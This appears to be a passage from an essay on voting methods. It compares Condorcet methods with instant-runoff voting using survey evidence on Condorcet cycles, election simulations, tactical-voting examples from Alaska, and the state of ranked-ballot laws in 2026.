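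Most countries don't use ranked ballots, so for *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025), Salvatore Barbaro and Anna-Sophie Kurella reconstructed rankings from surveys. They used interviews conducted after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. If someone rated party B higher than party A, Barbaro and Kurella counted a vote for B over A. They counted equal ratings for neither party and assumed that anyone who rated only one of the two preferred it. They then added up these votes for every pair, treating each country as a single district.

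In the survey data, none of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru's in 2011. That cycle may be an accident of who answered the survey. When 10,000 new samples were drawn at random from the Peruvian respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, about 70 percent had no cycle. Peru's 2021 election had no cycle in the original survey, but about 11 percent of its new samples had one.

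Equal ratings might be hiding some cycles, since an indifferent respondent cannot contribute to one. Barbaro and Kurella therefore repeatedly reran the analysis, adding a small random number to every rating to break ties. Cycles appeared in more than 5 percent of these runs for only four elections. They suspect that cycles are so rare because of ideology. On average, respondents rated a party almost half a point lower for each step it stood away from them on an 11-point left-right scale, and preferences that depend only on distance along such a scale cannot form a cycle.

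This is strong evidence that cycles would rarely affect a national election, although ratings given to an interviewer are not ballots, and campaigns might change if a pairwise count decided the result. It removes a practical objection to the Condorcet criterion, but the mandate theorist's objection remains, and the same survey illustrates it. The Dutch liberal party D66 beat every other party in pairwise comparisons in 2010, 2017 and 2021, when its shares of the vote were 7, 12 and 15 percent. Many people who preferred D66 to each rival may have liked it, or they may only have disliked it less. The original ratings could help distinguish these cases, but Barbaro and Kurella used only the order of the ratings.

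### Core support or compromise

According to Slatky, FairVote holds that a candidate needs a substantial number of committed supporters before taking office. He adds that a country sometimes wants a leader who will move the centre instead of occupying it, and gives Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan as examples. These examples are awkward because both men became president with more than half the popular vote, so each was the Condorcet winner if those votes reflected first preferences.

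Foley and Maskin worry about the opposite danger, that requiring core support rewards candidates for exciting their own side even if the rest of the electorate can't stand them. In a polarised electorate, most Republicans prefer the Republican nominee and most Democrats prefer the Democratic one, so a candidate between them has few first preferences. Instant-runoff voting eliminates that candidate early and leaves voters to choose between the two sides.

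They illustrate this with the 2022 Senate election in Ohio, where the incumbent, Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, retired. They make what they call an educated guess that if he had run as an independent, JD Vance would have had 46 percent of the first preferences, the Democrat Tim Ryan 38 and Portman 16. Under instant-runoff voting, Portman would have been eliminated first, and Vance would have beaten Ryan by 55 to 45. Yet head to head, Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40.

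Foley and Maskin also use the example to answer the frequency data. Studies of past ballots include only people who ran. A centrist who expects to be eliminated first may decide not to run, and then no ballot will record a Condorcet winner who lost. Foley and Maskin think Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, who did not seek re-election to the Senate in 2024, are examples of such centrists.

This is a good reason not to treat the 536 elections as proof that the choice of rule hardly matters. But it is not evidence that the rule matters a great deal, since politicians retire for many reasons and the Ohio percentages are invented. A mandate theorist could accept every number and still ask why 16 percent should be enough. Foley and Maskin would point to the 54 percent who prefer Portman to Vance, so the disagreement is again about how much second preferences should count.

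They suspect that Americans care so much about first choices partly because plurality ballots have only ever let them mark a first choice. They propose an open primary that sends three candidates to the general election, where voters would mark the one they prefer in each pair. Officials could announce running totals for all three contests on election night, and nobody would see a table of first preferences with the winner at the bottom. First preferences could still be inferred from individual ballots, since a voter who chooses Portman over both Vance and Ryan ranks him first.

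### Simulations and incomplete ballots

Nathan Atkinson, Foley and Scott Ganz tried to measure the effect on polarisation with simulated elections. They placed 100,000 imaginary voters in each state on a line from left to right, based on how strongly respondents to a large American survey, the Cooperative Election Study, identified with a party. They picked four of these voters at random as candidates and had everyone rank all four by distance. After repeating this 100,000 times per state, they found that instant-runoff winners tended to be considerably further from the median voter than Condorcet winners.

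McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise with less idealized voters. They placed people on the line by how liberal or conservative those people said they were. In one version, voters left candidates who were too far from them off their ballots, with the cutoff chosen so that about a third of ballots named only one candidate, as in real American elections. In other versions, voters misjudged where the candidates stood, or stayed home if no candidate was close to them.

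With complete ballots and perfect information, McCune and colleagues got much the same result as the original study. In four-candidate elections in a polarised version of Alaska, the instant-runoff winner was on average 36 percent further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner. When they combined incomplete ballots, abstention and misjudgment, this gap shrank by about a third in Alaska and about three-quarters in Michigan. In some versions for some states, instant-runoff winners were slightly closer to the median than Condorcet winners. Incomplete ballots accounted for most of the change, while misjudging the candidates made little difference.

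The 100-voter election shows how this can happen. C beats A by 60 to 40 only because B's 35 supporters put C second. If 21 of them rank only B, C has just 39 votes against A's 40. A also beats B by 53 to 47, so A is now the Condorcet winner on the ballots, and both rules elect A. They agree because the ballots omit those 21 voters' preference for C over A, not because instant-runoff voting has become better at finding a compromise.

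McCune and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. When they made the voters in their polarised model of Alaska more realistic, the Condorcet winner's average distance from the median voter in three-candidate elections rose from 0.118 to 0.151, on a line one unit long. Supporters of Condorcet methods therefore can't assume that changing how ballots are counted will produce moderate winners if voters keep filling them in as they do now.

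Voters might rank candidates differently if ballots were counted pairwise. Under instant-runoff voting, supporters of a leading candidate have little reason to rank anyone else. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that in the election for governor, only a quarter of voters who ranked the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, first also gave a second choice. More than 67 percent of those who ranked a Republican first did so, after several Republican politicians had urged it. Voters evidently respond to the effect they expect their rankings to have. A pairwise count would give second choices more influence, which might encourage voters to fill them in, but it would also give them a reason to leave out a compromise candidate who could beat their favorite. The simulations assume that voters behave the same way under both rules, and their candidates are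 chosen at random, so they do not test Foley and Maskin's argument about who decides to run.

### Changing who drops out

Reformers could keep a familiar count in rounds and change only how it eliminates candidates. One proposal is to hold a runoff between the two lowest candidates in each round and eliminate the loser. This method elects C in the 100-voter election and would also have elected Begich. He and Palin had the fewest first preferences, and he would have beaten her and then Peltola.

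Foley and Maskin's "total vote runoff", which they also call Baldwin's method, uses Borda points instead. If there is no Condorcet winner, officials drop the candidate with the fewest points and repeat the process with those who remain. Officials could skip the search for a Condorcet winner without changing the result. Nanson proved that a Condorcet winner always has more points than average, so officials would never drop that candidate.

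The first column of figures below counts the 100-voter election in this way. In the second, 16 of A's 40 supporters dishonestly move B above C, which creates a majority cycle:

| | Honest ballots | 16 ballots changed |
|---|---|---|
| A's points | 93 | 93 |
| B's points | 82 | 98 |
| C's points | 125 | 109 |
| First to drop out | B | A |
| Final count | C beats A, 60–40 | B beats C, 51–49 |

In this election, the compromise candidate wins if everyone votes honestly. When A's supporters vote dishonestly, total vote runoff elects B, their last choice, because the points they give to B push A into last place. The runoff between the lowest two would have elected A on the same 16 ballots.

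The protection is only partial, as the Alaska ballots illustrate. About 47,400 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich second. With a runoff between the lowest two, 18,805 of them could have elected Peltola by falsely ranking Palin second, since Palin would then have eliminated Begich. Total vote runoff would have made the same tactic less predictable, assuming a ballot with only one name splits its remaining points between the other two candidates. If between about 20,000 and 24,600 voters had used it, Peltola would have been eliminated and Palin would have won, but if more had, Begich would have been eliminated and Peltola would have won. No campaign could control the numbers that precisely, so the attempt would have been very risky.

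To make such tricks harder, Foley and Maskin describe a third rule, which Maskin developed with another researcher. When there is no Condorcet winner, it drops the candidate with the lowest "diversity score". This is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 4 percent of voters submit. A candidate in the middle should score well, because some supporters will lean left and others right. In Alaska, Begich scores three and Palin two, since very few voters ranked Palin first and Peltola second. If Peltola's supporters created a cycle by burying Begich, the rule would drop Palin, and Begich would still beat Peltola.

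The rule relies on voters dividing roughly from left to right, and Foley and Maskin based the 4 percent cutoff on elections in Alaska and Maine, so the rule might work less well elsewhere. It would also be hard to explain to a losing candidate, particularly one with far more first preferences than the winner. All three proposals violate later-no-harm, which means that ranking a second choice can hurt a voter's first choice.

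### The law by December 2026

On 3 November 2026, Alaskans voted on whether to abandon the voting system they had adopted in 2020. They had narrowly rejected a first repeal in 2024, according to Lopez (2026) in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*. They rejected the second by a wider margin, 54 percent to 46, with support for repeal coming mainly from Republicans, according to Stone (2026) in *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*. The state certified the election on 23 November (Alaska Beacon, *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*, 2026).

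The repeal vote is little evidence of whether Alaskans would prefer a Condorcet rule, because that wasn't an option on the ballot. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, explains that the measure would have restored party primaries and general elections in which people vote for one candidate. It would also have repealed rules on disclosing political donations. Someone who thought Begich should have won in 2022 could reasonably have voted to keep the system, because changing how ranked ballots are counted is easier than bringing them back after a repeal.

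On the same day, Alaskans elected Kreiss-Tomkins governor and Peltola to the US Senate, both with a majority of first preferences, so both were Condorcet winners. Begich, by then the incumbent, kept the House seat. He led Bill Hill, an independent, by 47.5 percent to 41.7 in first preferences and by 51.35 to 48.65 in the final count. Since Begich beat Hill head to head, any Condorcet winner other than Begich can only have been one of the minor candidates, who shared about 11 percent of first preferences.

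Maine has used instant-runoff voting for state primaries and federal elections since 2018, and New York City first used it for city primaries in 2021. Florida and Tennessee banned instant-runoff voting in 2022, and more than a dozen states had bans by the end of 2025. In 2024, Missouri voters added a ban to the state constitution that forbids ranking candidates at all, so it would rule out most Condorcet methods too.

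Condorcet's approach has made much less progress in public elections. Marquette gave up Nanson's method, which satisfies the Condorcet criterion, in 1933. Foley and Maskin urged American states in 2025 to experiment with Condorcet's approach, but according to McCune and Wilson, instant-runoff voting was still the only ranked method used for single-seat political elections in the United States in February 2026.
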